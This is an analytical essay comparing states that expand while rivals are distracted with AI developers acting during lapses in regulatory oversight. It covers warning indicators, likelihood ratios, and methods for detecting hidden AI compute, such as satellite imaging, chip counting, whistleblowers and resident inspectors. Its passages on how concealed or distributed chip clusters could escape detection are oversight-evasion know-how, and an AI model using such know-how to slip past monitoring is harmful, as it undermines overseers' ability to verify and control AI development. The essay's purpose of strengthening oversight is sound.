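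Chinese leaders had decided even earlier. John Garver's study *China's Decision for War with India in 1962* (2006) places the decision in the first half of October, and they had given final approval by the 18th. Some writers suspect that Khrushchev told them about the missiles beforehand, but he could not have told them when the Americans would find the missiles. He had intended to reveal the missiles himself in November, after the American elections, so a Chinese attack planned around his timetable would have come a month later than it did.

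The timing of the fighting also counts against the idea that China used the Cuban missile crisis as cover. China halted its first offensive around 25 October, when the danger over Cuba was near its height, and attacked again in mid-November, more than two weeks after Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles. If China had been using the crisis as cover, it would most likely have kept attacking in late October.

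The dispute with India adequately explains when China attacked. India had been setting up posts in disputed territory since late 1961, sometimes behind Chinese ones, and Chinese leaders also suspected that India had ambitions in Tibet. Indian and Chinese troops fought on 10 October, and two days later Prime Minister Nehru said publicly that he had told the army to clear the Chinese from Indian territory. Winter was also about to close the passes.

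In June 1962, Chinese diplomats in Warsaw asked for and obtained an American assurance that Washington would not support an invasion of the mainland from Taiwan. China was therefore freed from worrying about a second front by diplomacy rather than by American distraction. The missile crisis may have helped China with Moscow, because the Soviet Union needed support during the crisis and briefly took China's side against India.

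### The western Paracels, 1974

The Paracels are small islands in the South China Sea. From the 1950s China held the eastern group and South Vietnam the western one. On 19 January 1974 their ships fought a short battle, and by the next day China controlled all the islands, including the area around Antelope Reef, where it has been building recently.

The circumstances favoured China. American combat troops had left Vietnam the year before, Congress had banned further American fighting there from August 1973, and President Nixon was in deepening trouble over the Watergate scandal. He also wanted good relations with China. South Vietnam asked for help, but the American navy stayed away.

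The Chinese case lacks an equivalent of the Tsar's council or Hassell's note. Official Chinese histories describe the battle as a counterattack in self-defence and contain little about American weakness. South Vietnam had given China some recent provocation. In September 1973 it announced that it was incorporating some of the Spratlys, another disputed group further south, into one of its provinces, and it was selling offshore oil exploration rights. M. Taylor Fravel's *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008) explains Chinese moves on offshore islands largely by the fear that China's claims were weakening as other countries occupied more of the islands.

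China may have hurried to take the islands because North Vietnam was likely to win the war and take control of them. North Vietnam depended on Soviet support, and it would be harder to take the islands from a victorious Soviet ally than from a failing government in Saigon. The American withdrawal gave China no particular reason to hurry, because the Americans were not coming back.

China did not move on the Spratlys in 1974, although South Vietnam was just as weak there. The Chinese navy would have struggled to fight so far from home, and China waited until 1988. This supports the earlier point that an actor has to be ready when an opportunity comes, but it doesn't settle whether American weakness determined when China acted in the Paracels.

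### Cases in which nobody moved

Accounts of opportunistic expansion usually leave out the times when a rival was occupied and nothing happened. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and his advisers expected Khrushchev to move against West Berlin, a Western outpost deep inside East Germany, but he didn't. Since 1958 he had been demanding that Western troops leave the city, and Soviet forces surrounded it. Oleg Troyanovsky, one of Khrushchev's aides, recalled that when a deputy foreign minister suggested putting pressure on Berlin in response to Kennedy's blockade of Cuba, Khrushchev told him sharply that he could do without that kind of advice.

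The Americans were occupied during the Cuban Missile Crisis, but they were also on their highest nuclear alert of the Cold War, and Kennedy had been thinking about Berlin from the first day. A crisis can make a busy overseer quicker to respond to a new threat from the same opponent.

In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, and American forces were heavily committed there for years. China did not attack Taiwan during that time. It probably lacked the ships to land and supply an army, and it also had a reason to wait. In November 2002 Jiang Zemin, then the party leader, had described the first twenty years of the century as a period of strategic opportunity, by which he meant time to develop the country. China's economy and navy grew a great deal while American forces were in Iraq and Afghanistan, an expansion that a list of invasions and territorial seizures would leave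 out.

Several dissatisfied states could have taken advantage of the war of 1870, and Russia and Italy did. Kovačević records that Italian troops occupied Rome on 20 September, after the French garrison that had protected the Pope went home. Austria-Hungary had lost a war to Prussia four years earlier and might have attacked while the Prussian army was in France, but Russia warned that it would do the same if Austria mobilised or joined the war, and Austria stayed neutral. Denmark, which had lost Schleswig to Prussia and Austria in 1864, also stayed neutral. Of these four states, histories of opportunism are likely to include only Russia and Italy, because they expanded.

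### Selection on the outcome

Choosing cases because the expansion happened is called selection on the outcome. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), by the political scientist Barbara Geddes, shows how badly this can mislead. Scholars had studied fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan, noticed that their governments suppressed trade unions, and concluded that suppression helped growth. Geddes found no such relationship when she looked at developing countries in general.

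A list of opportunistic expansions is worse, because its compilers choose cases in which a state expanded and its rival was distracted. Suppose, using invented counts, that a historian could find 500 years in which a dissatisfied state faced a rival that stood in its way.

| | State expanded | State did not expand | Share that expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival occupied | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Rival not occupied | 20 | 380 | 5% |

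In the table, the state was just as likely to expand when its rival was free as when its rival was occupied. If the second row instead held 4 expansions and 396 quiet years, the rate there would be 1%, and the state would be five times as likely to expand when its rival was occupied. The five expansions in the first row would make the same good stories of bold moves and busy rivals in both cases, so the stories alone can't show whether expansion was more likely when the rival was occupied. The real counts for dissatisfied states during American wars, given earlier, look more like those in the table.

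Historians have trouble identifying cases in which a state could have exploited a rival's distraction but did not. Governments rarely record that they considered an attack and dropped the idea, and historians don't agree on how busy a rival has to be to count as distracted. Clark's find from 1866 is valuable because it records a decision not to act.

Selection bias is less of a problem for conclusions about a single case. The meeting of October 1870 is good evidence that Russian leaders acted because France was beaten, regardless of how the case was selected, but it doesn't show how often such decisions happen. The grades also depend on which governments' archives are open. Both cases graded "strong" come from governments that later collapsed. The Chinese archives for 1974 are largely closed, so the "mixed" grade may reflect limited access to records more than the motives of Chinese leaders.

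### Choosing an analogy

Yuen Foong Khong, in *Analogies at War* (1992), studied how American leaders reasoned when they sent troops to Vietnam in 1965. Their favourite comparison was the Korean War. It shaped their views of the stakes, the chances of success, and how heavily they could bomb without bringing in China. Khong found that policymakers tended to pick analogies by surface resemblance and to keep them after others pointed out the differences. George Ball, a senior diplomat, explained at length why South Vietnam was not like South Korea, but his argument had little effect.

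In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed writing down the likenesses and differences between a past case and the present one before deciding anything. One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976, when officials thought of the deadly epidemic of 1918 and had about 40 million Americans vaccinated against a pandemic that never came.

A developer that releases a powerful model while a regulator is closed superficially resembles Gorchakov, but the differences deserve at least as much attention.

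#### A seizure or steady growth

All five historical moves can be dated, and comparing the date of the move with the date of the distraction was enough to weaken the usual story about 1962. Most growth in AI capability has no such date. At its usual pace, the best score on Epoch AI's index would rise by about 1.6 points during the 43-day shutdown of 2025. If developers had worked a quarter faster, they would have added another 0.4 points, which nobody could have detected because the gains from that year's record-setting models varied by more than 2 points.

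Checking dates still works for AI decisions that happen on a particular day, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and for changes of policy. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, it removed a limit before doing anything that the limit would have stopped, much as Russia claimed the right to a fleet it had not built. But other governments had imposed Russia's limit, and Gorchakov waited until they could not enforce it. Anthropic had made its own promise, and no overseer had the power to enforce it before or after the company dropped it.

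#### What rivals can see

In each of the five cases, the other side soon knew that something had happened, but it was unclear whether it would respond. Nobody could overlook German soldiers in Cologne or a Chinese flag on an island, even if the French misjudged how many soldiers there were. We can therefore learn a lot from these cases about how others respond to expansion, but very little about how they detect it.

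When AI is deployed internally, outsiders may not know there is anything to respond to, so looking for a visible move and an embarrassed protest doesn't work. The nuclear inspections in North Korea and Iran are a better guide, because inspectors had to work out what might exist in places they couldn't enter.

#### States, and firms under law

When Russia renounced the Black Sea clauses of the Treaty of Paris in 1870, no court could fine it, and Britain could only go to war, negotiate or accept the change. A government with the right laws can fine an AI developer or seize its emails a year after the event, and the developer's employees can resign and testify. A short distraction should therefore be worth less to a company than to a state.

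That depends on there being a law to apply. American developers needed no approval to release a model in 2025, so the comparison with a lawless international system was closer than it looks. Firms can also lobby for a weaker overseer, an option that states lack. When the actor is an armed force adopting AI, or a government that wants its own developers to hurry, the older cases apply more directly because the actor is again a state.

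#### Undoing the gain

A challenger that takes land usually needs time to make it hard to retake. The troops Hitler sent into the Rhineland in March 1936 were few and nervous in the first days, and a French advance might have made them withdraw. A few years later, Germany had fortified the border. An overseer that was busy for the first week could still have acted in the second.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, no later order can retrieve every copy, which makes the release harder to reverse than taking an island. An overseer has to act before the release, so a brief lapse in oversight could matter more than it did in any of the five cases. Hosted access is easier to reverse than either, because the company runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off, as Anthropic had to do with Mythos and Fable.

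Internal use of an AI model is partly reversible. A company can stop using the model, but it can't easily unlearn what the model discovered or remove its contribution to the design of the next one.

#### Time to prepare

Gorchakov sent his circular four days after the ministers met. Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland 24 days after telling his adjutant of his decision, and Khrushchev attacked Budapest four days after changing his mind. All three moves would have fitted inside the 43-day shutdown. Training a frontier model from scratch would take longer than that, and building a data centre for it would take longer still.

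The image of an actor who sees a chance and seizes it mostly doesn't fit AI training, but it fits deployment better. A company with a finished model is like the Soviet army in 1956, which already had divisions in or near Hungary waiting for orders. The company can bring a release forward by some weeks, or give a model more computers and wider permissions in an afternoon. Only long-lasting changes in oversight, such as a sixteen-month delay to a law, give it time to plan a new model around them.

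#### Competitors who are not overseers

France was both a competitor of Russia and one of the powers that could stop it. In AI, those roles belong to different parties. Google competes with OpenAI but can't block its releases, as a regulator can. Trouble at a competitor may even slow a developer down by easing the pressure to be first.

When Russia rejected the Black Sea clauses in 1870, it did not have to worry that other states would reject them first. A weakened regulator, by contrast, gives every AI developer in the country the same opportunity at the same time. A company may then hurry because it expects the others to, which makes it very hard to tell whether it is responding to the weakened regulator or to its competitors.

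### AI writers and the nuclear comparison

Writers on AI draw historical comparisons with nuclear weapons more often than with border disputes. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare rivalry over AI with nuclear deterrence. They argue that a state that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking it or, at the extreme, by attacking its data centres. The older cases are relevant here because the competitor is again also an overseer. If fear of sabotage is what restrains a state, it has most reason to push ahead when its rival is at war elsewhere. That assumes the rival would otherwise have noticed the project in time and been willing to strike, neither of which is certain.

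Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws on the history of inspections instead. He thinks checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking compliance with nuclear ones, if governments prepare the methods and legal powers well in advance. He focuses on AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. This is a closer analogy than an island, though it would not cover a small team adapting a model whose weights are already public.

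Neustadt and May recommend one more precaution, which they call Alexander's question. Russell Alexander, a public-health professor on the swine flu advisory panel, asked what new information would change his colleagues' minds about vaccinating everyone. Someone who compares a hurried model release to the Rhineland should be ready to drop the comparison on learning that the company set the date before the regulator's troubles began. Someone who thinks the timing was a coincidence should reconsider if a note like Hassell's turned up showing that the company had planned a later date and moved the release up partly because the regulator was absent.

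## What observers can watch for early warning

Alexander's question is most useful before anything has gone wrong, when nobody has a theory to defend. American intelligence agencies began answering a version of it in about 1948 by listing what the Soviet Union would probably do before starting a war. Each item was an indicator, an observable sign that is more likely if an expansion is under way than if it is not. Cynthia Grabo worked on such warnings for the American government for 30 years. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) condenses a classified textbook she wrote in the early 1970s.

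### From steps to triggers

An observer first lists the steps an expansion requires and the trace each step would leave. The observer then finds out how often each trace appears when no expansion is under way, which gives the baseline, and decides in advance how large a change will prompt a review. Here is an invented list for the coastguard whose neighbour wants to build on a reef.

| Step | Trace | Innocent explanation | Trigger for a review |
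|---|---|---|---|
| Survey the reef | A ship sails back and forth in parallel lines | Charting, fisheries research | More than three days in a month |
| Send dredgers | Dredgers leave their home port | Harbour maintenance elsewhere | Two or more head towards the reef |
| Build up land | Cloudy water, then dry ground in satellite images | Storms can cloud the water | Any new ground above high tide |
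| Guard the site | Patrol boats stay near the reef | A quarrel over fishing | Boats present every day for two weeks |

Grabo drew her lists of warning signs from logic, the other side's military doctrine and its recent behaviour. Some signs follow from logic because any country that attacks has to supply its troops, move or alert them, and give the order. The best guide is what a country did the last time it used force. American analysts refined their lists after watching the Soviet Union prepare to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968. People who watch AI developers have fewer past cases to learn from, so they have to rely more on logic.

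The baseline has to come from quiet periods. If the coastguard starts counting dredgers only after it becomes suspicious, it can't tell whether nine days of dredging in May is unusual. Five years of records might show that the neighbour dredges for eight or nine days every May, when the sea is calm. Grabo also warned against trusting daily reports that all is normal. Things are normal about 95% of the time, so an analyst with no current information could report that all is normal and usually be right.

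Fixing the trigger in advance also guards against people's tendency to fit new information to what they already believe. It may take a great deal of clear evidence before they consider another explanation. A coastguard that expects no trouble will find a harmless reason for nine days of dredging, and then for twelve. With a written trigger of ten days, it has to look again. But the trigger only starts a review, and Grabo insisted that ticking items off a list had never produced a warning by itself.

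Observers shouldn't wait to see every action on the list, because even a large mobilisation involves only a fraction of them, and the other side sees only a fraction of those. In 1962 the Soviet Union moved thousands of troops and the equipment of whole missile regiments towards Cuba without a rumour reaching the West from inside the country. American analysts noticed something unusual only because the force had to travel by sea. The steps that an actor can't hide are therefore worth watching.

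A list of indicators is a poor guide to when the move will come. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had been waiting at the border since early May, whereas in 1956 the Soviet Union took only a few days to prepare its intervention in Hungary. For this reason the agencies stopped dividing their indicators into long-range and short-range. An actor that has finished preparing may show no new signs when its rival becomes busy.

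Grabo thought the most useful tool was a plain chronology that recorded every oddity under the date it happened, not the date somebody reported it. She wanted it to include the actions of the observer's own side, because a deployment that looks aggressive may be a response to those actions. By the same reasoning, a chronology of possible opportunism should include the overseer's elections, shutdowns and staff cuts.

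### How much a sign is worth

A sign's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the sign is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. Suppose the coastguard thinks there is a 10% chance that its neighbour is about to build on the reef. Dredgers leave port in 80% of the months before such a project and in 20% of other months, so their departure has a likelihood ratio of 4. In 100 months like this one, dredgers would leave in 8 of the 10 when the neighbour is about to build and in 18 of the other 90. If the coastguard sees them leave, the chance that the neighbour is about to build is therefore 8 out of 26, or 31%.

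The calculation is quicker with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 4 gives 4 to 9, which is 31% again. Suppose the coastguard then learns that the neighbour has ordered runway lights that fit no existing airfield, an independent sign that also has a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying by 4 again gives odds of 16 to 9, or 64%.

A second sign adds much less evidence if it shares a cause with the first. Suppose the second piece of news is that barges have left the same port as the dredgers, instead of the news about lights. Both would also leave for a contract to deepen a harbour up the coast. If barges go with the dredgers 95% of the time when the neighbour is about to build on the reef and 90% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06, and the news raises the probability of building from 31% to 32%. Similarly, a developer that rents more computers and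 hires more engineers in the same month may just have raised money.

Reports that seem independent can also repeat information from a single source, which Grabo called "false confirmation" in *Warning Intelligence* (1987). If three newspapers quote the same unnamed official, their reports count as one sign.

The absence of warning signs is also evidence if someone was watching for them. If the coastguard checks the port and finds the dredgers still there, the probability of building falls from 10% to under 3%. If the coastguard is so busy that it would notice a departure only half the time, the lack of a reported departure lowers the probability only to about 7%. A month without reports is therefore least reassuring when the overseer is occupied, though officials may be most inclined to accept it then.

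These answers depend on the starting figure. If the chance of building had started at 1%, the dredgers and the lights together would raise it to just 14%. Nobody knows such numbers exactly, and Grabo recommended the method mainly as a discipline for analysts, who must judge each piece of evidence separately, including the pieces they would rather ignore, and can then see where they disagree with colleagues.

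### False alarms and tired watchers

In the coastguard's example, 18 of the 26 departures are false alarms. Even a useful indicator of a rare event produces more false alarms than correct ones unless its likelihood ratio is very high. But a crew that has already sailed to the reef five times for nothing will be slow to respond to the next alarm.

A warning that is correct when given can also look false later if the planned move is postponed. Early in the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. The deputy head of German military intelligence passed some of the warnings to the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. When the attack came on 10 May 1940, neither the French nor the Dutch had put their forces on alert. Grabo blamed the many earlier warnings, which had caused disbelief in the last one.

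In the spring of 1973, Israel called up some of its reserves because it feared an attack that did not come. It was slow to call them up again before Egypt and Syria attacked in October. American analysts also failed to foresee the war. Batchelder's *Combating Surprise* quotes an official review that called their analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong".

After missing a real threat, people tend to see new ones on little evidence. According to Grabo, many of the American officials who had been least receptive to the signs before the invasion of Czechoslovakia became the most worried afterwards that the Soviet Union might invade Romania too. There was almost no sign of Soviet troops gathering on Romania's border, and the warning analysts tried to calm people down. Similarly, a regulator that has just missed one developer's secret project may mistake ordinary job advertisements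 for signs of another.

Matching the response to the probability wastes less on false alarms. Suppose sending ships to the reef costs the coastguard 10, and stopping the dredging early saves it 20. The ships are worth sending if the probability of dredging is above 50%. A reconnaissance flight costs 1 and would show whether the ships are needed, so it is worthwhile above 10%. At 31%, the coastguard should send the plane and keep the ships at home. At 64%, it can justify sending the ships even if the plane is unavailable. Grabo made much the same point about Pearl Harbor. She thought a 10% chance of a Japanese attack would probably have been enough to make the navy disperse its fleet.

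An official who receives a warning may still do nothing. National Intelligence University (2024) treats warning as a process meant to prompt a response, and Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, places outcomes on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. If a coastguard analyst spots dredgers in the first week but the admiral doesn't read the analyst's note until the sixth, the outcome falls somewhere in the middle.

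#### Watchers who are needed elsewhere

In a crisis, analysts have to read many new reports, write more summaries and attend more meetings, so they have little time to go back to what arrived weeks earlier. Grabo thought that the best warnings usually came from studying weeks or months of evidence together, and she wanted some analysts to do only that.

She was describing the crisis that the analysts are trying to understand. They presumably understand a second, unrelated problem even less well. If the coastguard moves its reef specialist to the ferry disaster, it loses the person most likely to notice the dredgers while its ships are also tied up. In the earlier model, the chance of noticing and the chance of responding then fall together. If each falls to half its normal level, the chance of stopping the neighbour falls to a quarter of normal.

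Old files are easy to cut in quiet years because nobody asks for them. For about ten years hardly anyone wanted the American studies of how the Soviet Union had handled Hungary in 1956. Demand returned in the summer of 1968, as Soviet forces gathered around Czechoslovakia.

### Signs of territorial expansion

New ground in a satellite image is the strongest sign on the coastguard's list because there is hardly any other explanation for it, but it appears only once the reef is already changing. Cloudy water appears sooner but is weaker evidence. Cloud cover can hide a reef from ordinary cameras for weeks, though radar satellites can image the reef through it.

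Dredgers are useful to watch because a large reclamation project needs them and they are slow, bulky and few. International rules require most large ships to broadcast their identity and position by radio, so anyone with access to a ship-tracking service can follow them. A gap in a ship's broadcasts near a disputed reef is weak evidence that it is going to build there, because receivers miss signals in crowded waters and some crews switch off their transmitters for fear of pirates. If such gaps occurred on 60% of voyages to build on reefs and 40% of other voyages, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and a gap would raise the probability of building from 10% to 14%. That increase would be enough to justify buying a satellite image of the area, but not to accuse anyone.

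A state that increases its patrols may be preparing to take territory, or it may only be responding to more patrols by its rival. The rival's coastguard should first check its own logs to see whether it has been patrolling more.

Grabo thought a large build-up of forces was often the best single sign that a state intended to attack, because states seldom pay for one without expecting to use it. This sign is less useful for predicting the small seizures that states now prefer, because landing a few dozen men on an empty island takes no mobilisation and the boats may already be nearby.

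### Signs of growing AI capability

Large AI data centres are easy to detect because they need land, building permits, power and cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite pictures as an independent check on permits and company statements. Because construction is slow, it is a good early sign of what a developer will be able to do, but a half-built data centre is weak evidence of whether a short gap in oversight made the developer hurry.

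*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it, in order to assess whether governments could enforce a treaty limiting AI. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could see | Data centres with at least this much power |
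|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, out of place on a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between the figures above and below |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Data centres become easier to detect at about 10 MW because of their cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where a cooling tower would be unusual, since only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a computer program that searches satellite pictures for data centres, which found every one above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a very small sample, and they acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis. Intelligence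 agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites.

#### Counting chips

Observers can also start from the total number of advanced AI chips, which is fairly well known because only a few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China without a named owner, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners not yet identified.

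Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, since nobody can hide more chips than are missing. The limit depends on their guess about what further tracing would find. It would be 4.5 million based on the public figures alone.

A million is an upper limit that assumes one owner has every missing chip in one place. If the chips were as powerful as H100s, the site would draw about 1,000 MW, a hundred times the level at which satellite detection begins to work well. The owner could instead split the chips across a hundred sites of 10,000 or a thousand sites of 1,000. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that developers are getting better at training one model across many data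 centres, so they prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret buildings. Deliberate concealment lowers the odds of detection further, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Observers can learn little about internal deployment from counting chips or knowing who owns them. Epoch has located the buildings that hold only about 15% of the world's frontier chips, or roughly 3 million. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch may not know who is using even those chips, because developers rent computers from other companies under terms that are sometimes secret.

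#### Hiring and insiders

Some AI progress needs very little hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new techniques behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. Testing whether a technique still works in a large model takes much more computing power, so developers become easier to detect as they get closer to using what they have found.

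Researchers are easier to count than small computing clusters. Scher puts the number who matter to frontier AI at tens of thousands or fewer. An observer could watch for a team that stops publishing, or for a company that suddenly hires specialists in a field it had ignored. Both signs have many innocent explanations, since AI companies constantly poach each other's staff. Automation may also weaken this indicator, because a developer whose AI systems do most of the research would not need to recruit.

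Scher also suggests testing a developer's models for gains in ability that its declared research can't explain. Such tests could reveal research that left no trace in hiring or construction, but only after it had improved the models. For most purposes, an employee who knows about the project is more useful than any of these signs.

### Signs of AI deployment

A public release is easy to date but usually comes after months of internal use, so observers who want early warning need earlier signs. Langan-Riekhof and Lin (2026) argue in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that once a new technology is in use, it may be too late to influence how people apply it.

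Contracts sometimes give early warning. A notice that a ministry is buying access to a model for 50,000 staff may appear before most of them have used it. Observers can usefully compare the purchase with the ministry's earlier contracts. If the ministry has always paid for a small trial first and now skips it, they have reason to ask what has changed.

Developers can change their safety policies without announcing it, so an observer can save a dated copy every week and compare it with the last one. Removing a limit is a stronger warning sign than rewording it, particularly if the developer was about to reach it. But a removal, such as Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause, doesn't show that a lack of oversight prompted the change.

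A missing safety report is a good warning sign only if the developer normally publishes one. Suppose a company published a safety report on the day of each of its last ten releases, then released a model without one. That is a clear break from its usual practice, and an observer could treat it as a warning once the report is a week late. The company may have skipped the tests to save time, or the report's editor may be ill. A letter asking for the report would help the observer find out which.

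The number of incident disclosures is harder to interpret, because an increase may mean that a developer's systems are causing more trouble or that the developer has become more honest. The delay between an incident and its disclosure is a better measure. If a developer's usual delay grows from one week to three months while the incidents remain similar, outsiders are learning less about current use.

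### Signs that oversight is weakening

Observers can apply the same method to the overseer. If they notice a gap in monitoring as it opens, someone else can watch more closely until it closes.

Workload per person is often more informative than the number of staff. The Pentagon's testing office went from about 3 programmes per civilian post to nearly 6 when Hegseth cut its staff in 2025. A congressional committee that had committed to a review if the ratio reached 4 would have begun one that June, without waiting for an auditor to report in 2026.

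Expansions may become more common while the inspection rate holds steady, as in the inspection game, so a steady count of inspections doesn't rule out a problem. A falling count is still worth investigating. It also helps to record what the inspectors did, because an office under pressure can keep its count steady by replacing two-day visits with telephone calls.

Publication dates are most useful as a warning sign when an overseer publishes often. The two CAISI evaluations that Senator Budd cited came out more than seven months apart, so by that measure alone, the agency's silence from June to November 2026 was not yet unusual. A monthly bulletin would have been conspicuously late by August. Reports of officials telling the agency to stop publishing were much better evidence than the gap itself.

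When an overseer has lost access, the best measure to watch is the age of its latest verified figure. For Iran's most highly enriched uranium, that figure dates from June 2025.

When a legislature publishes these figures, it may reveal an office's staff shortage to a developer or neighbouring state that could exploit it. Publishing them is probably still worthwhile in most cases, because the firms an office inspects will soon notice that the visits have stopped, whereas legislators and the public may have no other way to find out.

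### Monitoring that continues when people are busy

Some monitoring instruments, such as radars, cameras and power meters, keep recording during an emergency because nobody has to decide to start them. They have to be installed beforehand, and they are useful only as long as the side being monitored leaves them in place. Someone also has to read them while there is still time to act.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how such instruments might work for AI. They interviewed 18 experts and set out six ways for states to check each other's use of thousands of chips over several months. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence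 work. They treat satellite images as a supplement because the images are less robust than these six methods.

The technical methods would suit a busy overseer best, but they are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until engineers solve a long list of problems. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If a data centre's owner let inspectors in, they could count the chips and install cameras now.

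Whistleblower channels could also start soon. They suit this problem because an emergency at the regulator doesn't distract a developer's employees. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But if an expansion breaks no law, there is no penalty to share, and American developers have needed no approval to use a new model internally. A fixed reward, or protection from dismissal, would be more useful in such cases.

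The chance that someone speaks up depends heavily on how many people know. If 100 employees know about a project and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With five employees, it is 10%. This assumes they decide independently, but colleagues who share a loyalty to the company may not.

A standing duty to report moves work from the overseer to the actor. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A dishonest developer may still leave things out, but it then has to lie to a regulator instead of saying nothing. If reports are due on a fixed schedule, overseers can also easily notice when one is missing. This doesn't work for incident reports, because nobody outside the developer knows when one is due.

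Resident inspectors are an option between sensors and visits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes something similar for AI companies. Resident inspectors already work on site, so an emergency elsewhere doesn't delay their inspections unless headquarters calls them away to help with it.

Surprise visits, requests for documents and newspaper investigations are the first checks to decline when people are busy, because someone has to choose to start them. Even governments with time to spare can be reluctant to do so. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no state has ever demanded one.

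Automatic monitoring makes it more likely that someone will notice an expansion while overseers are busy, but does much less to make a response likely. An overseer can prepare part of its response in advance. For example, a licence for driverless lorries might require a safety report every three months and lapse if the report is more than two weeks late. The manufacturer would then have to stop its lorries even if the whole licensing office were busy with a ferry disaster, though the police would still have to enforce the rule if the manufacturer kept running them.

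## How to tell exploitation from coincidence: China's building at Antelope Reef

Between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, China turned Antelope Reef, a sandbar in the South China Sea, into an island of nearly 1,500 acres. Commercial satellite photos made the work easy to detect, but observers disagree about what its timing means. The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, while China was still dredging. Ta Nea, a Greek newspaper, reports that analysts think America's growing involvement in that war made the project possible. Brookings' *How the Iran war benefits China's global ambitions* (2026) argues more broadly that America's setback in Iran has "widened a lane" for Chinese influence.

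Antelope Reef lies in the western Paracels, which China took from South Vietnam in 1974 and which Vietnam and Taiwan still claim. China was enlarging an outpost it had held for half a century, so it did not have to dislodge anyone.

### Five tests

Five questions help distinguish a move prompted by a gap in monitoring from one that merely coincided with it. An analyst should establish the dates of the gap before answering them.

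1. Did the activity begin after the gap did? A gap can't prompt something that started earlier, unless the actor saw it coming. A later start proves little if the gap was long, since some projects would have begun during it anyway.

2. Did the pace change at the gap? The baseline can come from the same project before the gap or from similar projects.

3. Could the actor foresee the gap? Deliberate timing is more plausible if it could, as with the Israeli attacks around American elections.

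4. Could the actor have moved the action to another time? If it had to act that week, the timing says nothing about the overseer.

5. Did comparable activity elsewhere stay flat? If activity rose just as much in places where the occupied overseer had never mattered, a general build-up explains it better. Activity should also have risen wherever that overseer was the main restraint.

Some of these answers matter more than others. Most building work can wait, so learning that a project could have waited barely raises the suspicion of exploitation, but a start date months before the gap lowers it a great deal.

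### When the dredging began

Major dredging at Antelope Reef began in October 2025, according to the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a Washington project that tracks disputed reefs by satellite (AMTI, 2026). Defense News (2026), citing Newsweek, reports that dredging began after the middle of that month along the eastern and southern edges of the lagoon.

Other accounts suggest that dredging began in December. Rahmat (2026), in *China begins constructing new island in South China Sea*, describes a November satellite picture in which the reef looks largely undisturbed. Powell (2026), in *China’s Paramilitary Wall Rises Against Vietnam Around the Paracel Islands*, tracked dredgers leaving ports near the Pearl River estuary in December and switching off their position signals as they sailed south. Damien Symon, who drew public attention to the dredging in early January, told Reuters he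 spotted the first signs in December, according to AsiaOne's *China completes first stage of work at disputed South China Sea reef* (2026). Even the Washington project's later article, AMTI's *Is a New Chinese Runway Taking Flight at Antelope Reef?*, implies a December start, since it places August eight months after dredging began.

The most likely explanation for the conflicting dates is that a few vessels began cutting at the edges of the lagoon in October and the main fleet arrived in December. The word "major" is hard to reconcile with the November picture, but the disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion about the war. The work began about four months before the war if it started in October, and nearly three months before if it started in December.

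| Period | At the reef | Overseers and rivals |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | First dredging, at the edges of the lagoon | The American government shuts down for 43 days |
| December 2025 | Militia ships arrive and the main dredging fleet leaves port | 102 American reconnaissance flights over the South China Sea |
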